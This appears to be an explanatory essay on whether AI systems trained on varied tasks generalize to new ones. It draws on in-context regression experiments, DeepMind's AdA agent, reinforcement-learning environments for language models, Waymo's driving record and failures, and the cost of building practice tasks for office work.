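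The first solution therefore always gets the better training score. With up to about 64 tasks, the transformer matched it, doing very well on old tasks and badly on new ones. With more tasks, its results on new ones gradually approached those of ridge regression. To find the point where its behaviour changed, Raventós and colleagues gave the transformer more training on the same $M$ tasks. With few tasks, the extra training made it more like the first solution. Starting somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, it made the transformer more like ridge regression instead. Just above that threshold, the transformer did as well as ridge regression on new tasks, although it had seen each training task about 3,900 times.

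Raventós and colleagues blurred the first solution by whatever amount helped it most on new tasks, and the transformer still did better. This suggests that the transformer wasn't just storing the training tasks in a blurred form because it lacked the capacity to store them exactly. The researchers suspect that something in the training process favours general solutions, but they don't identify it.

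Lengthening the lists from 8 numbers to 16 and then 32 roughly doubled the threshold each time. A system that relied on having stored a similar task would need far more training tasks. With 8 numbers, it would need about 800 for a new task to have, on average, one training task pointing within 30 degrees of it. With 32 numbers, it would need about 26 billion, which is more than 30 million times as many, while the transformer's threshold rose fourfold. Chollet's remark that any amount of training covers zero percent of an infinite space is literally true here, but the transformer still learned new tasks.

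But every task in the experiment was linear, with the same kinds of inputs and noise, and the transformers were tiny. The threshold also can't be carried over to large models, because making the smallest transformers bigger raised it, while widening a larger one had no effect. Raventós and colleagues acknowledge that no one knows how to divide the text of the internet into tasks and count them. They also found that more data without more variety can make a model worse at new tasks, and this may hold for large models too.

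The new tasks also came from the same bell curve as the old ones. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, tested transformers on tasks outside the training region. Each task was a vector of ten numbers with a fixed length, so tasks differed only in direction. They trained each transformer on directions within a certain angle of a chosen one. When that angle was below about 120 degrees, the transformers did well only inside the training region. Above it, they did about equally well in every direction, including those almost opposite the chosen one.

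This is real extrapolation, but training within 120 degrees already covers most possible directions. In ten dimensions, that region contains about 94 percent of them, because most directions are close to a right angle from any given one. In three dimensions, where the threshold was about the same, it contains 75 percent. Other kinds of change were harder. Goddard and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which transformers failed when the inputs came from a different distribution. Transformers also largely failed when the rule connecting inputs to outputs changed, even after training on varied tasks.

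### A vast space of games

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), by DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, tested the idea on tasks closer to ordinary activity than regression. It describes AdA, an agent that moves around a simulated three-dimensional world and picks up and combines objects. Each task paired a world (a layout of terrain and objects) with a game (a goal and some rules). For example, a rule might be that when a yellow sphere and a black cube come close together, both disappear and a purple cube appears. Some games had hidden rules, which the agent had to discover by experiment.

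The agent played each task several times in trials of 10 to 40 seconds. The world reset after each trial, but the agent kept its memory of earlier ones. Its weights stayed fixed during a task but its memory could change, so training rewarded the agent for using early trials to gather information.

DeepMind combined 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games to generate a pool of 25 billion tasks, out of more than $10^{40}$ possible ones. Most random tasks were too easy or too hard to teach the agent much. One selection method compared the agent's score with that of a player that did nothing, and kept only tasks that looked useful for learning. A second method, which worked better, estimated how far the agent fell short of the best achievable score on each task and kept an archive of the tasks with the largest shortfalls. Both methods did much better than choosing at random, and the tasks they selected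 became more complex as the agent improved.

The team then wrote 30 new games by hand and gave them to the agent and to human players. Both improved at a similar rate from one trial to the next. The longest test allowed 13 trials, which take less than nine minutes. The human players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores, so the rates of improvement are a better comparison than the scores. The agent also improved with further trials on more than 80 percent of 1,000 other unseen tasks, which came from the generator.

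AdA trained for 100 billion steps, which is over a century of continuous play even if each step was a single frame of the game. It therefore learned extremely slowly during training, though once trained it learned new tasks about as quickly as a person.

AdA failed where its training had gaps. In a game called Spacer Tool, players had to use one object as a tool to move another. People could do this and AdA could not. AdA had learned to experiment with combinations of objects through constant practice, but the team notes that situations requiring a tool were extremely rare in the training world. So the ability to learn also depends on which tasks the training covers. A larger pool of tasks helped. Agents that trained on 25 billion tasks scored higher than agents of the same size that trained on 200 million, especially on the tasks they found hardest. But even the handwritten games were built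 from the same set of goals and rules as the generated ones.

### Language models and unfamiliar kinds of task

Neither the regression transformers nor AdA was trained on text. A language model starts with broad knowledge, which might make variety in later training either less necessary or more useful. Several groups have tested this in practice environments since 2025.

In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) built 400 environments by hand. Each one generates endless problems of one kind, such as sorting a list or solving a Sudoku, and checks the answers. They set 50 environments aside and trained four small language models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 of the others. All four models did better on the 50 unseen kinds of problem each time the number of training environments rose. Since a single environment can already generate unlimited problems, the improvement came from training on more kinds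 of problem.

The 50 test environments came from the same people as the training ones, and all 400 consist of short, self-contained problems. Zeng and colleagues therefore also tested models on six outside benchmarks of mathematics, coding and logic. They took a model that had stopped improving on its original 136,000 practice problems and trained it on all 400 environments. Its average score rose by 3.37 percentage points. Continuing the original training instead raised it by only 0.49 points, despite using over three times as much computation. Variety helped on tests the team had not written, though the gain was modest.

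Training on varied problems can also help more than training on a larger number of realistic ones. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) compared training on 25,000 real programming-contest problems with training on 20,000 artificial ones from four environments. The artificial set led to better results on mathematics, which neither set was meant to teach. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports a similar result for a much larger model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Training by trial and error on a wide range of artificial office-like and tool-using tasks substantially improved the model's results on three outside benchmarks of tool use, while training only on coding and web search did not improve them.

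The studies with discouraging results mostly trained on a narrow range of tasks. In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained models in single domains and found that the gains carried over inconsistently, sometimes vanishing on problems that needed a different pattern of reasoning. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025), training on mathematics improved results on unseen mathematics problems of every difficulty, but it barely helped with code or science and made the larger models worse at logic puzzles. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) trained agents in one environment at a time. The agents improved a great deal in that environment and usually a little in others, though the gains varied widely between test environments. These results fit the regression experiment, in which more training on too few tasks made the transformer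 more specialized.

It is hard to predict which environments will help, and more realistic ones don't always help more. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) found that training on Sokoban, a simple puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, helped more with simulated science tasks than training on a more realistic household simulation did. The paper recommends environments that contain more information and require more planning. It also found that having the model reason step by step during training preserved its performance on other tasks, even when this didn't improve performance on the training tasks.

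Adding environments may bring diminishing gains. *EnvFactory* (2026) reports that tool use improved more between 50 and 75 environments than between 75 and 85, and suggests that the later environments overlapped with the earlier ones. But the first step added 25 environments and the second only 10, so we would expect a smaller gain from the second even if each environment helped equally. *Agent World Model* (2026) found that training in up to 1,000 automatically generated environments improved performance in unseen ones.

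Most of this work measures whether a model does better on its first attempt at a new task. AdA was instead trained to improve over repeated attempts. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) applied that approach to language models. Its method, LaMer, rewards a model for its results over several attempts at a task, so the model can benefit from exploring in an early attempt if that improves later ones. Between attempts, the model reflects on what happened, but its weights don't change. LaMer beat ordinary trial-and-error training by 11 percent on Sokoban, 14 percent on Minesweeper and 19 percent on a simulated web shop. It also did better on harder and previously unseen tasks. This is the most direct evidence here that training can improve in-session learning in language models, although games and a simulated shop are very different from most jobs.

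### Whether the million-fold gap measures the wrong thing

Charlie O'Neill answered Patel's June 2026 essay by distinguishing training from use. O'Neill accepted the million-fold gap but argued that it measures the wrong process, because training, though wasteful, produces a model that learns quickly when someone uses it. On this view, comparisons with people should count the data a model needs within a session.

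In a follow-up essay, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel set out the same case more fully, as the view of optimists about current methods. It starts from his earlier point about the amount of training data. Even a hundred trillion training tokens, spread over a billion sessions, come to only 100,000 per session, about what a person hears and reads in 50 hours. The optimists also think a model may never need to change its weights after release. If a new employee takes six months to become useful, a model with a large enough context window (the amount of material it can take in at once) could hold all six months of material.

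AdA adapted to new tasks in minutes after a century of play, which shows that inefficient training can produce a fast learner. Whether this addresses Patel's wider concern depends on how far the fast learning extends beyond the kinds of task used in training.

Held-out tests give only limited evidence about that. When the training and test tasks come from the same generator, the test score estimates

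$$\sum_t p_G(t)\,c(t)$$

where $p_G(t)$ is how often the generator $G$ produces task $t$. Coverage in use depends instead on how often the world produces it. If a generator never makes some kind of task, the test contains no information about it, however many unseen examples it includes. Suppose a model succeeds at 90 percent of the tasks a generator can make and 30 percent of other tasks. If a fifth of its real work is of the other kind, it will succeed 78 percent of the time, while the held-out test continues to show 90.

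*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) criticizes researchers for using "environment scaling" to mean several different things: collecting more attempts at a fixed benchmark, adding tasks under fixed rules, and building new worlds with different rules. The paper treats the last as the important one for general intelligence, because a new world can change which actions are available, what effects they have and what the agent can observe. By this standard, the regression tasks all belong to one world. AdA's games had different rules, but always of the same form. Outside benchmarks are a stronger test because other people chose the tasks, but they still tend to share many features with practice environments, such as clear instructions and an answer that someone can check soon afterwards.

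Much real work can't be repeated, and its results may take months or years to arrive. Patel gives the examples of building a business, winning a court case and helping a candidate win an election. Nobody can rerun these a thousand times to find out which decision mattered. Developers therefore can't train on such tasks directly, and have to hope that skills from repeatable tasks carry over. Patel doubts that they will, partly because Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, remarked that a model may perform worse on long material if it was trained on short material. If skills don't carry over from short tasks to long ones, Patel asks, why would they carry over from office exercises to starting a company? He admits he may be reading too much into the remark, and calls the matter an open empirical question.

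In-session learning may also be shallower than learning that changes the weights. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* suggests that it probably recombines representations a model already has rather than building new ones. The regression results are compatible with this, because a transformer that has learned to fit any linear rule in a session has still learned only linear rules. Recombination might be enough for most office work, but this limit would matter more for work that needs a concept unlike anything in the training data.

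Fast learning also has a practical limit, because it takes a lot of memory. Patel's example is Llama 3 70B, an older open model from Meta. Its working memory grows by 320 kilobytes for every token it reads in a session, about 35 million times the 0.075 bits per token that training stored in its weights. At Patel's rate of 2,000 words an hour, six months of eight-hour working days would come to about two million tokens. Each job would then need roughly 670 gigabytes, nearly five times the size of the model. Video would need far more, since one hour takes up around a million tokens. Newer designs compress this memory, and Patel does not think architecture is the main obstacle. He is more worried that what a model learns in a session is lost afterwards unless developers find a way to put it into the weights.

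## Self-driving cars, rare events and new cities

AdA learned in a simulation, where its mistakes hurt nobody. Driving is the everyday skill that companies have spent longest trying to teach machines from data and sell. Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009 and is now owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, has got furthest. Its taxis carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, but they still meet situations that their training did not prepare them for.

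### The learner driver and the fleet

In his June 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel estimated that a teenager needs about 20 hours of practice to learn to drive. Waymo's cars have driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. At an average of 20 miles an hour, that would be about 13.6 million hours, or nearly 700,000 times as much. The ratio only gives a sense of scale, because those miles reflect use of the cars as much as training, and the total excludes simulations and supervised test drives.

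A sixteen-year-old starting driving lessons has been awake for roughly 93,000 hours and has spent them learning how objects move and how people behave, including that a child may run into the road after a ball. Knoche compares the lessons to fine-tuning, a short period of extra training after nearly two decades of general preparation. Patel counts all sixteen years and still finds that Waymo and Tesla needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data. Waymo's driverless miles alone don't support a ratio that large, because they amount to 13.6 million hours, only about 145 times the teenager's 93,000. Reaching Patel's range requires adding simulated driving or recordings from Tesla owners' cars, or counting each camera's output separately.

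Dubey and colleagues (2018) disguised a video game, and players' slow progress through it suggests that earlier experience can matter a great deal. Knoche describes how the researchers drew meaningful objects as plain blocks, added decoys, hid which surfaces and ladders a player could use, made things with the same function look different, and turned the game on its side. When they hid the main object cues all at once, people explored almost at random, and many resorted to memorizing moves. Most of these changes barely affected a learning program that played a smaller, related game, because it had never relied on such cues. But the players kept their basic visual skills and their intuitions about physics, so the experiment doesn't show how a person with no experience would learn.

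Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, accepts that comparing 30 hours of lessons with a fleet's data is unfair. In a reply to Knoche's essay, he proposes a fairer test, in which a general learning program spends the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, and then gets 30 hours in a real car with minimal instruction. He argues that no known program could then drive like a person. If one could, he says, somebody would have used it already, because that would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done.

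Knoche gives a 60 percent chance that a much larger version of an existing game-playing program could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. The larger version would need over 1,000 times the memory of the computer in a current Tesla, which could explain why nobody has built it. At eight hours a day, two years of driving is about 5,800 hours, nearly 200 times what Byrnes allowed. Knoche also agrees that some algorithmic ideas are still missing. So Byrnes seems to be right about current methods, but this doesn't show how well a slow learner can drive once it has had enough data.

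### The safety record

Waymo combines road driving, simulation and mapping. Road driving supplies recordings of real traffic. In simulation, engineers can replay a recorded scene with changes, such as a cyclist who turns earlier, and can create dangerous scenes that the fleet would seldom meet. The software can therefore practise rare tasks without waiting for them to happen. A detailed map gives the software the locations of lanes, signals and crossings in advance, so it mainly has to work out what is moving and what has changed. Like a chess endgame table, the map stores answers beforehand, but unlike the table, it can go out of date because roads change.

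According to Waymo, its cars had 95 percent fewer crashes involving a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or three for every 58 or so. They also had 82 percent fewer crashes with any reported injury and 82 percent fewer in which an airbag went off. The smallest statistically significant reductions were in rear-end crashes, with 48 percent fewer involving a reported injury and 41 percent fewer in which an airbag went off. The count includes crashes regardless of who was at fault, so some of the remaining ones may be other drivers running into Waymo's cars.

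Waymo's researchers calculated the human crash rate from police-reported crashes and estimated mileage for passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. Dense districts have more crashes, so they weighted each area by how much Waymo drives there. They also raised the human rate for injury crashes because a federal study estimates that about 32 percent of these are missing from police records. Without that adjustment, Waymo's injury-crash rate would still be about 74 percent lower than the human rate. They did not make this adjustment for serious injuries or airbag deployments.

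Waymo did this analysis itself, but it published the methods in peer-reviewed journals, and outsiders can reproduce the results from public data. A more important limit is that the analysis compares Waymo's cars with the average human driver, who is sometimes drunk, tired or looking at a phone, and often drives an older car. A sober, attentive driver in a new car would be harder to beat. The researchers also couldn't adjust for the time of day, and the cities in the comparison get little or no snow. None of this comes close to explaining a 95 percent difference. Very inefficient training has produced a driver that is much safer than the average person on ordinary city streets.

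Crash rates, like the coverage formula, weight situations by how often they occur, so they can look excellent even when cars handle particular rare situations badly. They also leave out failures that injure nobody, such as illegally passing a school bus without hitting anyone or blocking a junction for half an hour. Injury statistics do cover crashes like the one in January 2026, when a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, according to NHTSA, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration.

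### Dropping the car in another city

In the 2024 interview with Patel, Chollet used self-driving cars to argue that trained systems cope badly with novelty. He said a car that worked in the Bay Area would fail in New York, or in London, where people drive on the left. He added that "you cannot even make it generalize to a new city", because the car needs training on each environment.

Waymo prepares for each new city before opening its service there. In Germany, it planned to start by mapping the streets and running tests with specialist drivers at the wheel, according to Digital Journal's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026). Waymo later removes the human supervisors, a step that *Waymo will soon go fully autonomous in four more cities* (Holt, 2026) reported on 8 July for San Diego, Las Vegas, Tampa and Denver. At the start of September, Waymo began gradually admitting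 the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, which brought its service to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Waymo's *From the road* (2026) announced on 14 October that anyone in San Diego or Tampa could now hail a ride, fourteen weeks after the announcement about supervisors.

The results in newer cities are a better test of Chollet's claim than the dates. If the skill carried over poorly, cities that Waymo entered later should have more crashes per mile. The figures from Waymo for crashes with any reported injury show no such pattern:

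| City | Driverless miles to June 2026 | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 million | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |

Austin has less than a quarter of Phoenix's mileage and a slightly lower rate of injury crashes. Atlanta's rate is based on only about seven crashes, but human drivers would have had about 55 over the same distance.

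Chollet's prediction about a car with no preparation may well be right, though no company has a reason to test it. The stronger claim, that a car can't generalize to a new city, looks wrong. Mapping streets is different from relearning how to drive, and supervised testing may mostly confirm that the existing skill works. London remains a harder case than any of these five cities because Londoners drive on the left. Denver will also be informative, since it gets plenty of snow and is entering its first winter with the service.

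It is harder to tell whether each city needs less preparation than the last. Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and in San Francisco about three years later. In 2026 it was preparing several cities at once, and in October it added nearly 250 square miles across five existing areas within a week, as Lambert reports in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (2026). Each new place may take less work, or a richer company may be doing the same work in more places at once. We can't tell which from the dates, but we could from the number of supervised miles per city.

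### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there. Traffic lights went dark. Fortune (2025) reports that some Waymo cars stopped before a junction with their hazard lights blinking, while others stopped in the middle and forced drivers to swerve around them. Waymo suspended its service.

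The unfamiliar part of the outage was the number of dark traffic lights. These cars' software already treats a dark light as a four-way stop, and the cars crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But before moving the car, the software sometimes sends a request to a remote human agent to confirm that crossing is safe. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) explains that the outage produced so many of these requests at once that the answers came late.

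A made-up example shows how quickly such a system can become overloaded. Suppose 1,000 cars each send one request an hour, and an agent needs 30 seconds to answer. Twelve agents are more than enough, because they can answer 1,440 requests an hour. Then the lights fail, and each car needs an answer after every five minutes of driving. The agents can still answer only 1,440 requests an hour, so each car gets an answer about every 42 minutes. It drives for five of those minutes and stands still for the other 37. Most of the fleet is blocking the road, even though every car has the same software and every agent is competent.

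Some stopped robotaxis also made the problem worse by blocking others, according to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the software and the remote agents treat each car as a separate case. A training set of single cars at single junctions would not include these jams, even if it covered every dark traffic light in the city.

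During the outage, Waymo instructed its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves, according to Smart Cities Dive. Bloomberg Government's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reports that three days after the blackout, the company announced a fleet-wide software update meant to let cars cross dark junctions more decisively. That should reduce the number of requests, but it also means fewer human checks at junctions where the software may be wrong. Fortune reports that Philip Koopman, a self-driving car safety researcher, saw the episode as a failure of operational management. That seems fair, since the company had a workable rule for the junctions but too little capacity to carry it out.

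### The school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, Waymo cars began driving on too early after stopping for such buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's own explanation, traces this to a software release of 20 August. The software already had a feature to keep cars from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. The new release changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. As a result, the software sometimes classified a waiting Waymo car as being in the way and moved it forward while the bus was still loading.

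School buses had not changed, and the cars had handled them before. The company had failed to anticipate how an old feature would interact with a new one. More driving data from the summer of 2025 would not have revealed the problem, because the faulty combination did not yet exist. A company that keeps retraining its system also has to keep checking the system's existing skills.

The first known case occurred on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October, and on 30 October Waymo decided to send out a correction ahead of its normal schedule. The correction began reaching cars on 5 November and had reached all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November, eight weeks after the first known case and 18 days after the decision. Waymo knew of 12 citations related to the fault and no collisions. Changing the habits of 3,000 human drivers would almost certainly take longer than 18 days. But the fault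 had also reached the whole fleet in September, in the same way as the correction.

The correction did not end the problem. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus with its arms extended. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent a remote agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five human drivers also passed the bus during that stop, so people with ordinary general intelligence did no better, though they were probably careless rather than confused.

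In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the correction had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified came after November 2025. The correction could still have lowered the rate of incidents, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months and the period afterwards was longer. But the later incidents suggest that the August fault was not the only cause. Waymo replies that it has had no citations since March 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

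Waymo also tried to fill the gap directly by meeting with the Austin school district in December 2025 to discuss collecting data on different patterns of bus lights, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). A person who understands the rule about school buses seldom needs to study how each bus flashes. Gathering more examples was a natural fix for Waymo. A company can justify the effort for a situation this common and dangerous, but it can't do the same for every rare situation, as the arithmetic of rare tasks shows.

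### Staying away from the gaps

Developers can also raise coverage by changing which situations the system encounters. In the coverage formula, this means lowering $p(t)$ for a task the system can't do, instead of teaching it the task. Waymo does this when it limits its service to an area it has mapped.

Waymo handled two recalls in 2026 the same way, by restricting its service while it worked on a full solution. In one, NHTSA reported that the company's cars might slow down for standing water on faster roads and then drive into it. Waymo tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps, and all affected cars had these changes by 20 April. In the other, NHTSA reported that cars could enter a closed construction zone on a freeway and continue at speed. Construction is one way a map goes out of date. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it could update the software to detect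 and avoid such zones.

These are sensible measures, and a taxi company can take them because a cancelled ride costs it little. But a customer who needs a taxi in a storm can't get one. A safety record built up under such limits measures how well the cars drive where the company lets them, while human drivers face few comparable restrictions.

### Asking for help and stopping

Remote agents cover some of the situations that remain. Let $c$ be the car's coverage, $d$ the chance that its software recognizes an uncovered situation as a problem, and $h$ the chance that a remote agent then gives the right answer in time. The share of situations that end well is

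$$c + (1-c)\,d\,h$$

if we assume that covered situations always end well. With $c = 0.999$, $d = 0.9$ and $h = 0.95$, failures fall from one situation in 1,000 to about one in 6,900. A modest amount of human help therefore does the work of a great deal of extra training. If an emergency reduces $h$ to 0.2, failures rise again to about one in 1,200.

Each of the failures above affected a different part of this formula. After the August release, the software moved cars forward because it had wrongly classified them as obstructions. A system that is confidently wrong does not request help, so $d$ was low. In the Austin incident in January, the software flagged its uncertainty, but the agent was wrong. In the blackout, the agents may have been right nearly every time, but many answers came too late, so this was the only one of the three failures where more agents would have helped.

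When help doesn't come, the car can stop. Under the standard definition of Waymo's level of automation, which the NTSB cites, the system should handle a failure and come to a safe stop without a person taking over. Staying stopped is right in front of a school bus, but in a dark junction it may protect the passenger while obstructing everyone else. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes that the San Francisco outage also knocked out mobile networks, and raises the possibility of hundreds of stationary robotaxis being in the way after an earthquake, flood or fire. At a city hearing about the blackout, Waymo acknowledged that its hotline for emergency crews had been slow to answer. According to SFCTA, San Francisco's transport authority, both the company and city officials agreed that the cars depended too much on those crews to move them.

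Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, argued in Insurance Journal that the outage showed the need to regulate remote assistance, and School Bus Fleet reports that a Senate investigation has raised concerns about it. Remote assistance also complicates the answer to Patel's question. Waymo's cars drive within chosen limits and can consult people, so their crash record can't show what training on a wide range of situations would achieve alone. It does show that training need not cover every situation if the ones left out are rare, recognizable and spread out in time.

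Claims Journal cites reports that Waymo plans to expand its fleet fivefold, to 20,000 cars. If each car kept sending requests at the same rate, the company would need about five times as many agents. Waymo therefore has a strong financial reason to train its cars to send fewer requests, even though handling rare situations depends partly on recognizing when to request help.

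## Practice tasks for every office job

Waymo has spent seventeen years on driving alone, whereas AI companies are now paying experts to write practice tasks for one kind of office work after another, so that a single model can rehearse much of what accountants, lawyers and analysts do at a computer. This is the closest anyone has come to the plan Patel put to Chollet in 2024, although the models learn from practice tasks instead of the recordings of workers' screens that Patel suggested.

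For the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at the startups that build practice environments and the AI companies that use them. One of their examples is a copy of Excel in which a model has to summarize revenue by region from a table of raw sales data.

### From a spreadsheet to a change in the weights

Someone who knows spreadsheets writes the instruction, supplies the raw data and prepares a correct summary. Engineers build the copy of Excel, which has to respond to clicks and typing much like the real program. They also write the task's verifier, which compares the model's summary with the correct one.

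The model then attempts the task. It receives a screenshot or text description of the screen, chooses an action such as opening a menu, receives the new screen and chooses again. When it stops, the grader gives it a score of 1 for a correct summary and 0 for anything else.

One attempt reveals very little, so the developer runs the task many times, always from an identical fresh copy. A widely used training method, GRPO, compares these attempts with each other. If attempt $i$ scores $r_i$, its *advantage* is

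$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

If 4 of 64 attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of about 3.9 and each failure about −0.26. Training adjusts the weights to make the actions in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed ones slightly less likely.

The score doesn't show which action led to success. A successful attempt may include a pointless click, and training will reinforce that too. Over many attempts, pointless clicks appear in both successes and failures, so their effects roughly cancel out, while the step that matters appears mostly in successes. The method therefore depends on being able to repeat the same task easily and many times.

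If every attempt gets the same score, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks that the model already passes at least 2 or 3 percent of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. At a 2 percent pass rate, the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts is

$$1 - 0.98^{64} \approx 0.73$$

and in 128 attempts it is 0.92. One interviewee would drop a task once the model passes it about 70 percent of the time. Developers may also include some tasks that the model can't do yet, because they become learnable as it improves on the others.

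### Who sells the exercises, and for how much

Developers began with practice tasks in mathematics and programming, where a computer can easily check answers. Barber and Denain found strong growth in business tasks such as filing expense reports, updating customer records and making slides. In his June 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel describes job listings for people to turn old documents into polished Word files, write realistic securities filings or produce template market research. He says each skill takes at least hundreds of experts.

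A copy of an ordinary website costs about $20,000, while a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost around $300,000. One copy can support hundreds of tasks. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, though an especially complex programming task can cost $20,000. Buyers who want exclusive rights pay four or five times as much. Mechanize, a startup that builds environments, estimates that training on one task uses about $2,400 of computing, so a company that saves a few hundred dollars by buying a badly made task may waste far more on computing.

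Badly made tasks are common. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many suppliers use AI to hastily copy a website, and the result is too buggy to be useful. Suppliers can find experts easily enough, but they struggle to keep them motivated and to check their work. They also have to make sure the experts aren't having a language model write the tasks.

Using existing software as a source of tasks would avoid some of this. *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), an essay for Mechanize, proposed giving a model a detailed specification of an existing program and having it write a new program that behaves identically. The grader can run both programs on the same inputs and compare the results. The internet has a huge amount of software to copy, from small command-line tools to professional applications and games.

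Barnett and colleagues also estimated how much practice developers would need. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems. A person working nonstop at five minutes a problem would need nearly six years to do them all. This kind of practice would have to grow a thousandfold, to about 6,000 years' worth of tasks, to match the computing that leading developers then used for training on text. Barnett and colleagues round this up to 10,000 years of nonstop work, which is over 40,000 years of full-time work at 2,000 hours a year.

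Copying programs would train a model to follow long instructions exactly and to recover from its mistakes, which office workers also need to do. But Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that writing thorough tests takes a lot of engineering and that programmers rarely have to copy software exactly. They also doubt that models trained this way would be competent at high-level management or open-ended planning. Their company sells environments, so it would profit if developers agreed that they needed many more.

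### What it would cost to cover the whole list

The US Department of Labor keeps a database, O\*NET, of the tasks that make up each occupation. Assume that it lists 20,000 tasks and that a developer wants practice material for all of them. This overstates the job, because many of the listed tasks are physical. The cost then depends mostly on how many practice tasks each listed task needs and what each one costs:

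| Practice tasks per listed task | Price of each | Total practice tasks | Cost of the tasks | Computing at $2,400 per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $200 | 400,000 | $80 million | $1 billion |
| 100 | $1,000 | 2 million | $2 billion | $4.8 billion |
| 1,000 | $2,000 | 20 million | $40 billion | $48 billion |

A thousand copies of complex programs, at $300,000 each, would add $300 million. In the middle case, the total is about $7.1 billion.

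AI companies can afford that. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year, and the tasks and software in the middle case would cost a little over twice that. The computing would cost about a quarter of the $19 billion that they say OpenAI was projected to spend on research computing in 2026. The computing might cost much less, since Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025) estimated only $10 to $1,000 of computing for a hard programming task. The most expensive case, at about $88 billion, would be far harder to justify.

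A developer gets less for each dollar in the expensive case. In the earlier model of rare tasks, ten times as many examples cut the unseen share to 32 percent of its previous level when the exponent $a$ is 2, but only to 68 percent when $a$ is 1.2. One entry on the list, such as checking financial records for accuracy, covers work at both a corner shop and a multinational bank, so a hundred examples may leave out much of that work.

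Labour could also raise the price. Mechanize describes its work as one engineer spending a week fixing one observed weakness in a leading model, according to Reed (2026) in *The Goodhart Singularity*. If all two million practice tasks in the middle case needed a week each, they would take 40,000 engineers a year. At $100 an hour, the rate Redwood Research assumes, that time would cost $8 billion. Tasks that share an environment take less time each, so suppliers can sell them for $1,000 apiece.

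A company that wants revenue has no reason to cover the list evenly. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Dylan Patel (2026) argue that the first trillion dollars of AI revenue will come from a few sectors where the best models bring high returns. Their benchmark, on which the best model scores 12 percent, covers fields such as chip design, finance and law, and leaves out government, real estate and insurance. If developers follow the same reasoning, they may not create practice material for rare tasks in less lucrative occupations, even though they could afford to cover the whole list.

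### The pipeline as the learner

Developers can spread the cost of training on common tasks over many sessions. In the middle case, $7.1 billion spread over ten billion sessions comes to 71 cents each. Dwarkesh Patel points out that machines took over some predictable jobs, such as travel agent, long before language models existed. He also takes AI companies' rising revenue as a sign that training models on more tasks is very valuable.

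A more ambitious version of the argument includes the companies as well as the models. The companies find valuable skills that their models lack, build exercises for those skills, add them to the next round of training, then repeat the process. This could automate most jobs within a decade or so even if no model ever learned as efficiently as a person. The process might also speed up. If training on many skills makes each new one easier to learn, each will need fewer exercises, and AI is already taking over some of the work of building them.

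On this view, the company and its models together form one large learner, which may learn faster than a person while using far more data. Models went from weak to very strong at mathematics within a couple of years of companies concentrating on it, while a human mathematician takes much longer to improve as much.

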